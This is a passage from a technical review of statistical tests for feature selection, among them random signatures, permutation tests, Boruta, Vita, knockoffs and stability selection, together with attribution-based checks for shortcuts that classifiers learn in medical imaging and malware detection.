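These tests included only patients with HER2-positive tumours, but proliferation predicts survival mostly in oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours. Venet and colleagues had already repeated their analysis on a second, broader cohort. The associations were weaker there, but only about 30% of the published signatures outperformed the best 5% of random sets.

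Haider, Wang and colleagues (2014) ran a larger test of whether random signatures fail in new cohorts. In *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, they developed a 36-gene signature from 225 candidate genes, using data from 70 patients. They then drew more than five million random pools of 225 genes, trained a signature on each pool in the same way, and tested the resulting signatures on four other cohorts.

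Of the five million random signatures, 1,138 (about 1 in 4,400) were significant in each of three cohorts. Chance alone would produce only about 625 (five million × 0.05³), even without Haider and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons. Significance in three independent cohorts is therefore good evidence that a signature predicts survival, but it doesn't show that its genes are special. No random signature was significant in the fourth cohort, which had 30 patients, and neither was the 36-gene signature.

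The 36-gene signature did better than 99.8% of the random ones, which easily meets the 5% standard. However, more than 9,000 random signatures (0.19%) did better than it did.

Random gene sets predict survival in only some cancers. In *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, Shimoni (2018) drew 5,000 random sets of 64 genes for each of 34 datasets. The sets were associated with survival more often than expected by chance in 17 datasets, less often in seven, and about as often as expected in the other ten. Adjusting for proliferation removed the excess in only two of the 17.

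Shimoni suggests that hidden subtypes explain much of the rest. If a dataset mixes two diseases that differ in thousands of genes, almost any gene set can separate them, and it will predict survival if one disease is deadlier. In a dataset that combined two types of brain tumour with very different prognoses, 99% of random sets predicted survival. Shimoni then used an algorithm to split the datasets into clusters of similar tumours. Of the 106 clusters from datasets in which unusually many random sets predicted survival, 65 no longer showed this effect. Smaller samples make any association harder to detect, but random groups of the same sizes lost the effect in only 32 cases.

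In another reply, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019), Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues kept each signature's genes but shuffled the outcomes among patients, and 40 of 48 breast-cancer signatures passed this test. This is compatible with Venet and colleagues' result, because shuffling the outcomes tests whether a signature is associated with survival at all, while drawing random genes tests whether its association is stronger than that of other genes.

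### Random subsets in 30 datasets

Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, extended the comparison to 30 datasets, mostly from gene studies. They trained random forests on random subsets of up to 2,000 features, drawing 20 subsets of each size. They compared these forests with ones trained on all the features. Their main measure was AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

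Small random subsets of the features predicted as well as the full set, or within 5% of it, on 28 of the 30 datasets. About 90 of 5,000 features were enough to tell handwritten fours from nines. One clear failure was a dataset of news articles, perhaps because a few words carry most of the information about an article's topic and a random subset usually misses them.

The evidence that random subsets predict as well as published selections is weaker. The table gives percent accuracy for the four comparisons in which all models using selected or random genes had the same number of genes.

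| Task | Genes per model | All genes | Published selection | One random set | Ensemble of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of lung cancer | 50 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 92.8 |
| Two types of leukaemia | 35 | 94.3 | 86 | 79 | 90.1 |
| Two types of leukaemia | 51 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 86 | 93 |
| Lung cancer from airway cells | 5 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 64.7 |

The published selection scored 7 to 13 points higher than a single random set every time. The ensembles of nine models, each trained on a different random set, closed much of the gap, but they could use up to nine times as many genes. Selection therefore helped when the number of genes was small, but this doesn't show that only the selected genes would work.

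A subset of features can predict as well as the full set on one test but not on another. Neekhra and colleagues used two lung-cancer datasets with the same 54,675 features, one with 114 samples and the other with 90. When they trained forests on the larger dataset and tested them on the smaller one, about 200 random features gave the same accuracy as the full set. When they swapped the training and test datasets, random subsets never reached the full set's accuracy, even though 50 random features had been enough when training and test cases both came from the smaller dataset.

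AUC matched in both directions, so the random subsets ranked the new patients about as well as the full set did. This suggests that it was the cut-off between "cancer" and "healthy" that failed to transfer.

### Running the comparison

Comparing a selected set with random ones requires no special software or biological knowledge:

1. Measure how well the selected set of k features predicts, using cases that played no part in the selection (to avoid the bias that Ambroise and McLachlan measured).
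2. Draw 1,000 random sets of k features from all the features measured.
3. Train and test a model on each random set in exactly the same way, including any tuning.
4. Count the random sets that predict at least as well. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,001.

If the selection method picks a few features from a larger pool, the fair comparison is with random pools, as in the pancreatic study. (Researchers use a similar random baseline for sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into learned directions.)

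If 400 of the 1,000 random sets predict as well as the selected set, the selected features may still predict reliably, but their accuracy is no reason to single them out. If only five do as well, the selected set carries more information about the outcome than most others, possibly because it measures a common factor such as proliferation more precisely. An analyst who suspects such a factor can remove its effect from every feature and repeat the comparison.

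A gene that causes the disease can also go unnoticed. Suppose that one of the 1,000 genes in the first example controls the rate of cell division and the other 999 respond to it. If the controlling gene's measured activity has the same correlation of 0.5 with the rate, sets without it predict as well as sets with it. Neekhra and colleagues recommend laboratory experiments that alter the genes. Switching off the controlling gene would slow cell division, but switching off any of the others would not.

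## Statistical tests of whether a feature beats chance

Comparing a gene set with random sets shows whether other genes would predict as well, but some of the randomly drawn genes also carry the signal. To test whether a particular feature beats chance, researchers need to compare it with something they know is meaningless, which they can create by shuffling the labels, shuffling the features or generating synthetic features. Each method breaks some relationships in the data and preserves others, which determines what passing the test means.

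### Shuffling the labels

A label permutation test leaves the feature table as it is and reassigns the labels to the cases at random. Genes that vary together still do, but any match between a gene and the new labels is a coincidence. The steps are:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the result, such as the cross-validated accuracy or a feature's importance score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases.
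3. Run the whole analysis again and record the new result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a result at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The ones are added because the real order of the labels is itself one of the possible orders. If the labels have nothing to do with the features, every order is equally likely, so the real result is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled results and will be in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, proves this and gives an example with five cars, whose weight and fuel economy have a correlation of −0.64. Five values have 120 possible orders, and 29 of them give a correlation at least that far from zero. The p-value is therefore 29/120, or 0.24, so even a correlation of −0.64 is weak evidence with so few cars.

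The proof requires the analyst to compute every result in the same way, including any selection of features. Suppose an analyst measures 10,000 noise genes in 100 patients and picks the one most correlated with the label. Its correlation will typically be about 0.39. If the analyst then shuffles the labels and tests only that gene, its correlation will usually be within 0.2 of zero and almost never reach 0.39, so the p-value will be about 0.001. If the analyst instead searches all 10,000 genes again after each shuffle, the best gene will reach 0.39 about half the time, and the p-value will be about 0.5.

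A permutation test that repeats the whole analysis on shuffled labels gives a valid p-value even if the analysis is flawed. When Ambroise and McLachlan selected 128 genes before cross-validating, the error was close to zero on shuffled labels too, so an error close to zero on the real labels would not have been significant.

The same shuffles can test individual features. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, describe a method by Altmann and colleagues that trains a new forest after each shuffle and records every feature's importance score. The method compares each feature's real score with its scores from the shuffled data. This also corrects the bias of impurity importance towards features with many categories, because the scores from the shuffled data have the same bias.

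When thousands of features are tested, some irrelevant ones will pass by chance. In *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak simulated 5,000 irrelevant features and kept those that scored higher on the real data than in any of 500 shuffles. An irrelevant feature has a 1 in 501 chance of doing this, so about ten should pass, and the median number that passed was ten.

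The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of null features among those selected. It sorts the p-values of all m features from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

i-th smallest p-value ≤ i × q / m,

where q is the target rate, and selects the first i features. Hemerik notes that the guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or depend on one another in a certain positive way. The procedure needs very small p-values, and those need many shuffles. With 10,000 features and a target of 0.1, a single feature can pass on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.00001, which takes about 100,000 forests. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and nothing passes unless at least 100 features reach it.

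Shuffling one feature at a time and retraining is even slower. Hapfelmeier and Ulm's version trains 400 forests per feature, or four million for 10,000 features. Konukoglu and Ganz (2014), in *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest*, avoid the extra forests by calculating how often a forest would split on an irrelevant feature by chance. Their approximate model accounts for the random choice of candidate features at each node, but not for the random resampling of cases.

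Label shuffling assumes that the cases are interchangeable when the features are unrelated to the label. If the data include ten scans of each patient, all with the same label, shuffling the scans separately gives different labels to scans of the same patient, and the p-values come out too small. The analyst should instead shuffle the labels between patients, so that all ten scans of a patient still share one label.

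A feature also passes if it is merely correlated with a relevant one. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between every feature and the label, so the comparison shows how features score when none is relevant, not how an irrelevant feature scores when it is correlated with a relevant one.

### Boruta and its shadow features

Boruta, named after a Slavic god of the forest, keeps the labels and shuffles copies of the features. Degenhardt and colleagues describe the procedure:

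1. Copy every feature and shuffle each copy's values among the cases. These copies are the *shadow features*.
2. Train a random forest on the real and shadow features together, and compute all the importance scores.
3. Compare each real feature's score with the highest score of any shadow feature.
4. Repeat with new shuffles. Keep the features that beat the best shadow significantly more often than not, and discard those that lose significantly more often.
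5. Continue until every feature is classified or the number of runs reaches a limit.

If a real feature and the best shadow feature were equally likely to win each run, the real feature would win at least 18 of 20 runs only about 0.02% of the time. The test accounts for the number of features by using the best shadow, which is the one that scored highest by chance among thousands of meaningless features.

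Repeating the comparison averages out the randomness of the shuffles and the forests, but not of the sample, because every run uses the same patients. If a noise gene happens to match the label unusually well in this sample, it will beat the best shadow in most runs, and more runs will make its relevance look more certain. Boruta also drops the shadows of the features it discards, which lowers the score that the remaining features must beat.

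Shuffling a feature removes its correlation with the other features. Comparing a feature with its shuffled copy is therefore a fair test for an irrelevant feature that is independent of the relevant ones, but too easy for one that is correlated with them. In Fröhlich and colleagues' five-feature example, the null feature X₃ would pass easily, because its correlation with the response was 0.8 and a shuffled copy's would be about zero. Boruta's users often want such features to pass, because they are looking for every feature that carries information about the label, including redundant ones.

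### Vita and the scores below zero

Janitza and colleagues' method, Vita, uses the thousands of irrelevant features already in a typical gene study instead of shuffling the labels or adding features. The permutation importance of an irrelevant feature should be equally likely to be above or below zero, while relevant features should score above zero. The scores below zero therefore show how widely the scores of irrelevant features vary.

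1. Split the cases at random into two halves and train a forest on each.
2. Compute each feature's permutation importance in each forest, using the half that the forest didn't train on, and average the two scores.
3. Collect all the scores that are zero or negative, and add a mirror image of each negative score on the positive side.
4. Use this symmetric collection as the *null distribution*, the spread of scores to expect from irrelevant features. A feature's p-value is the share of the collection that lies above its score.

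For example, if 4,950 features score below zero and none scores exactly zero, the null distribution has 9,900 values. A feature whose score is lower than 99 of these values has a p-value of 0.01.

The split into halves matters because ordinary out-of-bag scores aren't symmetric. Janitza and colleagues attribute a similar problem in cross-validation with three or more folds to the training cases that forests share. If a noise gene matches the label by chance in the shared cases, both forests tend to use it, and it may get a high score twice. Two forests trained on separate halves share no training cases.

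Janitza and colleagues tested Vita on gene data from five cancer studies after shuffling the labels. About 5% of the genes had a p-value below 0.05, as expected by chance. The version that uses out-of-bag scores was slightly off with thousands of genes, and with only 100 genes, about 10% had a p-value below 0.05. Vita also needs many irrelevant features, because otherwise there are too few negative scores to build the null distribution.

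They then generated labels that depended on 100 of the genes. When they made the genes independent, every method they tested missed most of the relevant ones. When the genes kept their real correlations, Vita often selected far more than 5% of the genes that had no effect of their own. Janitza and colleagues count such genes as relevant if they improve the forest's predictions, so by their definition selecting them isn't an error.

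### How Boruta and Vita compare

In their main simulation, Degenhardt and colleagues generated 100 cases, each with 5,000 features. The response depended on three hidden variables, and either 30 or 150 of the features were noisy copies of these variables. They counted the copies as relevant. In another version, the response was unrelated to any feature. They also analysed real data from two groups of breast-cancer patients, using 12,592 genes to predict whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors.

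| Measure | Boruta | Vita |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 150 relevant features found | 79% | 62% |
| Features selected when none of the 5,000 was relevant | 4 to 5 | 0 |
| Overlap between the two breast-cancer gene lists | 42% | 58% |
| Running time on the breast-cancer data | up to 2 hours | under 6 minutes |

With 30 relevant features, Boruta and Vita both found about 60% of them. In simulations with 150 relevant features, both had a median false discovery rate of zero. Boruta had more power, and Vita was more reliable when no features were relevant.

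Vita's result of zero is partly due to a strict setting, since Degenhardt and colleagues selected only features that scored above every value in the mirrored distribution. When no feature is relevant, the score furthest from zero is equally likely to be negative or positive, so Vita should select nothing in about half of all datasets. Degenhardt and colleagues had also tuned each method on the first simulated scenario to give similar false discovery rates, so other settings could change the comparison.

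A second simulation used correlations estimated from real breast-cancer genes. Both methods always found the 25% of relevant genes with the largest effects and never found the 25% with the smallest, but Boruta found more of the relevant genes in between. This simulation couldn't measure false positives, because every gene was strongly correlated with at least one other, and a gene might be selected only because it was correlated with a relevant one.

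The overlap for real patients is the number of shared genes divided by the length of the shorter list. When Degenhardt and colleagues divided by the total number of genes on either list, every method had an overlap below 20%. The patient groups also differed in measurement technology, which probably contributed to the low overlap.

### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but is generated without using the label. This makes it a fairer comparison than a shuffled copy when a null feature is correlated with relevant ones.

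*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced the knockoff method for linear models with at least as many cases as features. In *Panning for Gold* (2016), Candès, Fan and colleagues extended it to any number of features and any relationship between features and label. They wanted to avoid p-values, which are hard to obtain when there are many features. In their simulations of logistic regression with 500 cases and 200 features, a null feature passed the standard test at the 5% level between 17% and 19% of the time.

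**The two properties.** Knockoffs must satisfy two conditions:

- *Exchange.* Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
- *Independence from the label.* Once the real features are known, the knockoffs carry no further information about the label. This holds automatically if the analyst generates them without looking at the labels.

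Suppose there are two normally distributed features, X₁ and X₂, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One valid recipe is

knockoff of X₁ = 0.89 X₂ − 0.11 X₁ + noise

knockoff of X₂ = 0.89 X₁ − 0.11 X₂ + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.36 and is the same in both lines. The knockoff of X₂ then has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, just as X₂ does. If the label depends only on X₁, then X₂ and its knockoff are equally correlated with the label, and X₂ has no advantage. A shuffled copy of X₂ would be correlated with neither.

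Each feature in this recipe has a correlation of 0.6 with its knockoff. A lower correlation would make the two easier to tell apart, but the exchange property limits how low it can be. If X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.99, the same recipe would give each feature a correlation of 0.98 with its knockoff, and the method would have little power to select either feature.

**The statistic W.** The analyst trains one model on all the features and knockoffs together and computes an importance score for each. For feature j,

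W_j = importance of feature j − importance of its knockoff.

The score can be the size of a lasso weight, a random forest's importance score or almost any other measure, provided that swapping a feature with its knockoff flips the sign of that feature's W and leaves the other W values unchanged. The analyst can tune the model by cross-validation, as long as the tuning treats features and knockoffs alike.

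If feature j is null, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. To see why, suppose we swap the feature with its knockoff in every case. By the exchange property, the new table of features and knockoffs is exactly as probable as the old one. This remains true when we include the labels, because neither the feature nor its knockoff adds any information about them beyond what the other features carry. The swap changes W_j to −W_j, so values of 3 and −3, for example, are equally probable. We can swap any group of null features in the same way, so their signs are independent of one another. The argument fails for a relevant feature because the label depends on the feature and not on its knockoff, and W_j tends to be positive.

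**The threshold.** If about as many null features have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t, the number of values at or below −t gives an estimate of the false positives above t. It tends to be slightly too high, because a relevant feature can also have a negative W. The *knockoff+* procedure chooses the smallest t, among the absolute values of the Ws, for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

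and selects every feature with W ≥ t. Candès and colleagues show that the false discovery rate is then at most q for any sample size and any relationship between features and label, provided that the knockoffs are valid.

In this example, ten features have W values of 5.1, 4.2, 3.9, 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, −1.9, 1.5, −1.1 and 0.4, and the target rate is 0.2. The table shows the result at each threshold.

| t | Features with W ≤ −t | Features with W ≥ t | Estimated false discovery rate |
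|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 7 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The threshold is 2.2, and the procedure selects six features.

With a target of 0.1, knockoff+ would select none. The numerator is always at least 1, so the fraction can't be 0.1 or less unless at least ten features are selected. For a target q, knockoff+ must select at least 1/q features or none, so it is a poor choice when only three or four features matter. A version without the added 1 can select fewer, but it controls only a modified false discovery rate, which adds 1/q to the number of selected features before dividing.

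The guarantee applies to the average over repeated studies, and a single list can contain a much higher share of null features. At a target of 0.2, the probability that at least half of the selected features are null could be as high as 40%. The knockoffs are also random, so generating new ones from the same data may change the list.

In a British study of the genetics of Crohn's disease, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. (Researchers have also applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoders.)

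Candès and colleagues also describe a *conditional randomization test*, which keeps the labels and all the other features fixed and repeatedly redraws one feature from its distribution given the others. It uses the same p-value formula as label shuffling and had more power than knockoffs in some of their simulations. But it requires many model fits for every feature, whereas knockoffs require only one fit in total.

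### When the feature distribution is wrong

The analyst has to know the joint distribution of the features to generate valid knockoffs, which Hemerik calls a big assumption. Sometimes this distribution is known because experimenters set the features themselves, and genetics has well-tested models of how DNA variants occur together. Unlabelled data also help, since a study with 100 diagnosed patients may be able to learn the correlations between genes from thousands of other people. The 100 patients alone are far too few to estimate the roughly 50 million pairwise correlations among 10,000 genes without further assumptions.

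If the feature distribution is estimated badly, a null feature and its knockoff may no longer be equally likely to score higher. In the example with X₁ and X₂, if the analyst wrongly assumes that the two features are independent, the knockoff of X₂ will be unrelated to X₁ and to the label. If the analyst then measures importance by correlation with the label, the null feature X₂ will nearly always score higher than its knockoff, and the analyst will have no negative W to indicate the false positive.

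Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, calculated how much damage such errors can do. For each null feature, they compare the probability of the observed data with the probability of the same data after swapping the feature with its knockoff. The logarithm of this ratio measures the discrepancy, which is zero for perfect knockoffs. For any value ε,

false discovery rate ≤ q × e^ε + P(some null feature has a discrepancy above ε).

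If the target false discovery rate is 0.2, the actual rate is at most 0.22 when no discrepancy exceeds 0.1, 0.33 when none exceeds 0.5, and 0.54 when none exceeds 1. The discrepancy adds up over the cases, so an error in the estimated distribution that hardly matters with 100 patients can matter a great deal with 10,000.

These limits are worst cases across all importance scores, and the actual rate may be much lower. But Barber and colleagues cite simulations in which knockoffs matched only the features' means and correlations, and the false discovery rate exceeded its target because the features had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. As a remedy, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale, generate the knockoffs there and convert them back. The knockoffs are valid if the converted features are jointly normal, which isn't guaranteed even when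 each one is normal by itself.

### Stability selection

*Stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, tests whether a feature keeps being selected when the sample changes. It draws many random halves of the cases, runs the same selection method on each, and keeps the features selected in more than a set share π of the halves. If the method selects s of the p features on average, then

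expected number of false selections ≤ s² / ((2π − 1) × p).

With 10,000 features, 50 selected per half and a required share of 90%, the limit is about 0.3.

The formula assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with several relevant ones violates the second assumption, and a method that selects it in one half of the data will probably select it in most of the other halves. The opposite problem arises with the 1,000 interchangeable genes that all reflect how fast cells divide. The method may select a different 50 of them in each half, so there may be no gene that it selects in 90% of the halves, even though the signal they share is real.

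### A shortcut can pass all of these tests

At the hospital that uses its portable scanner, B, for patients who can't walk, scanner type has a correlation of 0.6 with illness. With records of 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, it would pass every test:

- **Label shuffling.** After a shuffle, the strongest of 10,000 features typically has a correlation of about 0.13. None of 1,000 shuffles would come near 0.6, so the p-value would be 1/1,001.
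- **Boruta.** The shadow features have no real link with illness, so scanner type would beat the best of them in nearly every run.
- **Vita.** The rule "B means ill" is right about 80% of the time in both halves of the data. A forest that learns it from one half will predict well in the other, and scanner type will get a high score.
- **Knockoffs.** If scanner type is unrelated to the other features, a valid knockoff assigns each patient to A or B at random. It says nothing about illness, and scanner type will have a large positive W.
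- **Stability selection.** The correlation is about 0.6 in every random half, so a sensible method will select scanner type almost every time.

The tests correctly detect an association between the feature and the label among the patients that the hospital samples. Scanner type therefore counts as a correct discovery under the false discovery rate. More patients from the same hospital would only make the result more significant.

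The knockoff test is stricter than the others in one respect: it tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other measured features. Suppose the records also show who can walk, and staff occasionally ignore the rule and use whichever scanner is free. Then, among patients who can't walk, those on scanner B are no more likely to be ill than those on scanner A, and the same is true among patients who can walk. Scanner type is now a null feature, and valid knockoffs would treat it as one. It would still pass label shuffling, because it remains correlated with illness overall. But if nobody recorded who could walk, scanner type would carry information that no other feature does, and even perfect knockoffs would select it.

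## Explanations and edited inputs as tests of what a model uses

Statistical tests can show that scanner type is associated with illness at a hospital, but not whether a particular classifier uses it. To find out, an analyst can change only the scanner type, from B to A, in patients' records and run the classifier again. If the average predicted probability of illness falls from 0.85 to 0.60, the classifier relies on scanner type.

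Editing an input to test whether a model uses scanner type is easy when scanner type has its own column in a table. In an X-ray, the sign of a portable scanner might be a metal marker, a difference in contrast or the patient's position, and the analyst has to suspect one of these before editing it. Explanation methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, can suggest what to edit.

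### How explanations assign credit

A *gradient* explanation scores each input by how much the output would change if that input changed very slightly. For a linear model with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂. For images, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest.

Gradients can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a classifier's score rises with the brightness of a marker until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the marker's brightness is 2, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero. But removing the marker would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by moving in a straight line from a baseline that represents an empty input, such as a black image, to the real input:

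attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the path.

For the marker, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. However, a pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. If the baseline is black, a black marker gets zero even if the model depends on it.

Other methods modify or replace the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to make a coarser map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, from the last layer back to the pixels.

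Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. Hiding one part at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If a classifier outputs "wolf" whenever it detects either snow or a wolf's face, and an image contains both, hiding just one of them doesn't change the output. A method called LIME hides random combinations of parts and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the parts left visible. If it hides each part half the time, the output is "wolf" every time the snow is visible but only half the time when the snow is hidden, so the simple model gives the snow a positive weight. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier relied on snow to identify wolves.

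### Sanity checks for heatmaps

A heatmap can look convincing without telling us anything about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether it does:

- **Random weights.** Replace the trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and see whether the heatmap changes.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the training labels, train a network until it has memorized them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

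Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

In heatmaps from integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost immediately. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the shape of the input shows up in the heatmap whatever the weights are. This is especially clear for handwritten digits on a black background, where all the background pixels score zero.

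A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that methods that don't modify gradients during backpropagation produced different heatmaps when the model's weights were randomized, though the results depended on how the weights were randomized. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on the model and still highlight parts of the input that the model doesn't use.

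### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

In the wolf example, anyone looking at the heatmap could see that the classifier was wrong to use snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each dataset, then trained networks on the results.

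To be sure which networks had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the tag to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

The table compares heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images. The researchers describe scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high.

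| Method | Hand X-rays: spurious network | Hand X-rays: normal network | Dogs: spurious network | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it, and for the dogs the heatmaps hardly differed between the two cases. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

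Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the user tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected them with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it detected the blur less reliably. When the user tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for spurious and normal networks were too similar to tell apart.

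They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. For spurious networks, people who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw an explanation, without a warning about possible shortcuts, gave a median of 3 for all three kinds of explanation, the third of which listed the most influential training images. With a warning, the median fell to 2 among people using TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two kinds. So explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew what to test for and had a tool to test it tended to reject the spurious model.

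*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticized the measures in this study and argued that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. The study's own results leave this possible. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four heatmap methods gave only weakly similar maps for spurious and normal networks (0.35 to 0.39). But a user with a single network has no second map to compare, and a heatmap of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

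*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures, and then misclassified a test image without the patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, so finding the cause required tracing the error back to the training images, where the patch was visible.

Heatmaps also work poorly for shortcuts that have no particular location in the image. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) obtained heatmaps for CelebA that focused on hair, foreheads and eyes, which did not make the gender shortcut obvious. They instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They picked the numbers that differed most between classes, varied one at a time and looked at how the rebuilt image changed.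 This revealed gender in CelebA and, in a dataset of lemons, the zoom level, because close-ups tended to show bad lemons. A person still has to decide whether such a property is a shortcut. The method also finds correlations in the data, which a given classifier may not use.

### What heatmaps respond to

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a more direct test of whether heatmaps reflect what a model has learned. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version.

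The networks trained on the informative watermark learned to use it. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern as in training, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 in every condition.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced heatmaps that highlighted them. Recoding the pictures so that bright areas had low values greatly reduced the importance assigned to the watermark, as we would expect from methods that multiply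 by the input.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues famously reported that LRP had exposed a network that recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. The network may well have used the watermark, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that LRP would have highlighted it even if the network had not.

However, a network may need to process an uninformative watermark so that it can subtract it and detect the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, which discards the signs. In the 2018 sanity checks, the signs changed more than any other part of integrated gradients, so signed heatmaps might separate the networks better.

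Other recent work compares heatmaps across models and whole datasets. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests the explanation methods themselves. It varies the share of training images that contain a shortcut from 0% to 100% and checks whether the importance of the real concepts falls as the model comes to depend on the shortcut.

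### Artifacts in malware detectors

Despite these problems, attributions have exposed shortcuts in computer security, where experts often know which parts of a file can't matter.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, studied detectors of malicious Android apps. In a large public collection, about 80% of all apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app markets. Researchers who sample from the collection without checking origin therefore get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

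Arp and colleagues measured the effect with two datasets, each combining 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones. The malicious apps came from Chinese markets in one dataset and from Google Play in the other. A standard detector caught 96% of the malware in the mixed-source dataset but 85% when every app came from Google Play. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were benign. The address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards "benign". The detector was linear, so this ranking came directly from its weights rather than from an approximate explanation.

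Arp and colleagues also examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in short pieces of code. Some buffer sizes (the amount of memory a program reserves) appeared almost only in safe code. Of 116 pieces with a buffer of size 32, 115 were safe. LRP gave high scores to brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers, many of them buffer sizes. These scores were hard to interpret alone, so they trained a linear classifier that used only short runs of three tokens. With about one-eighteenth as many parameters as VulDeePecker, it found 96% of the flaws, compared with VulDeePecker's 82% at the same false-positive rate. This supports their conclusion that VulDeePecker combined telltale tokens instead of following the logic of the code.

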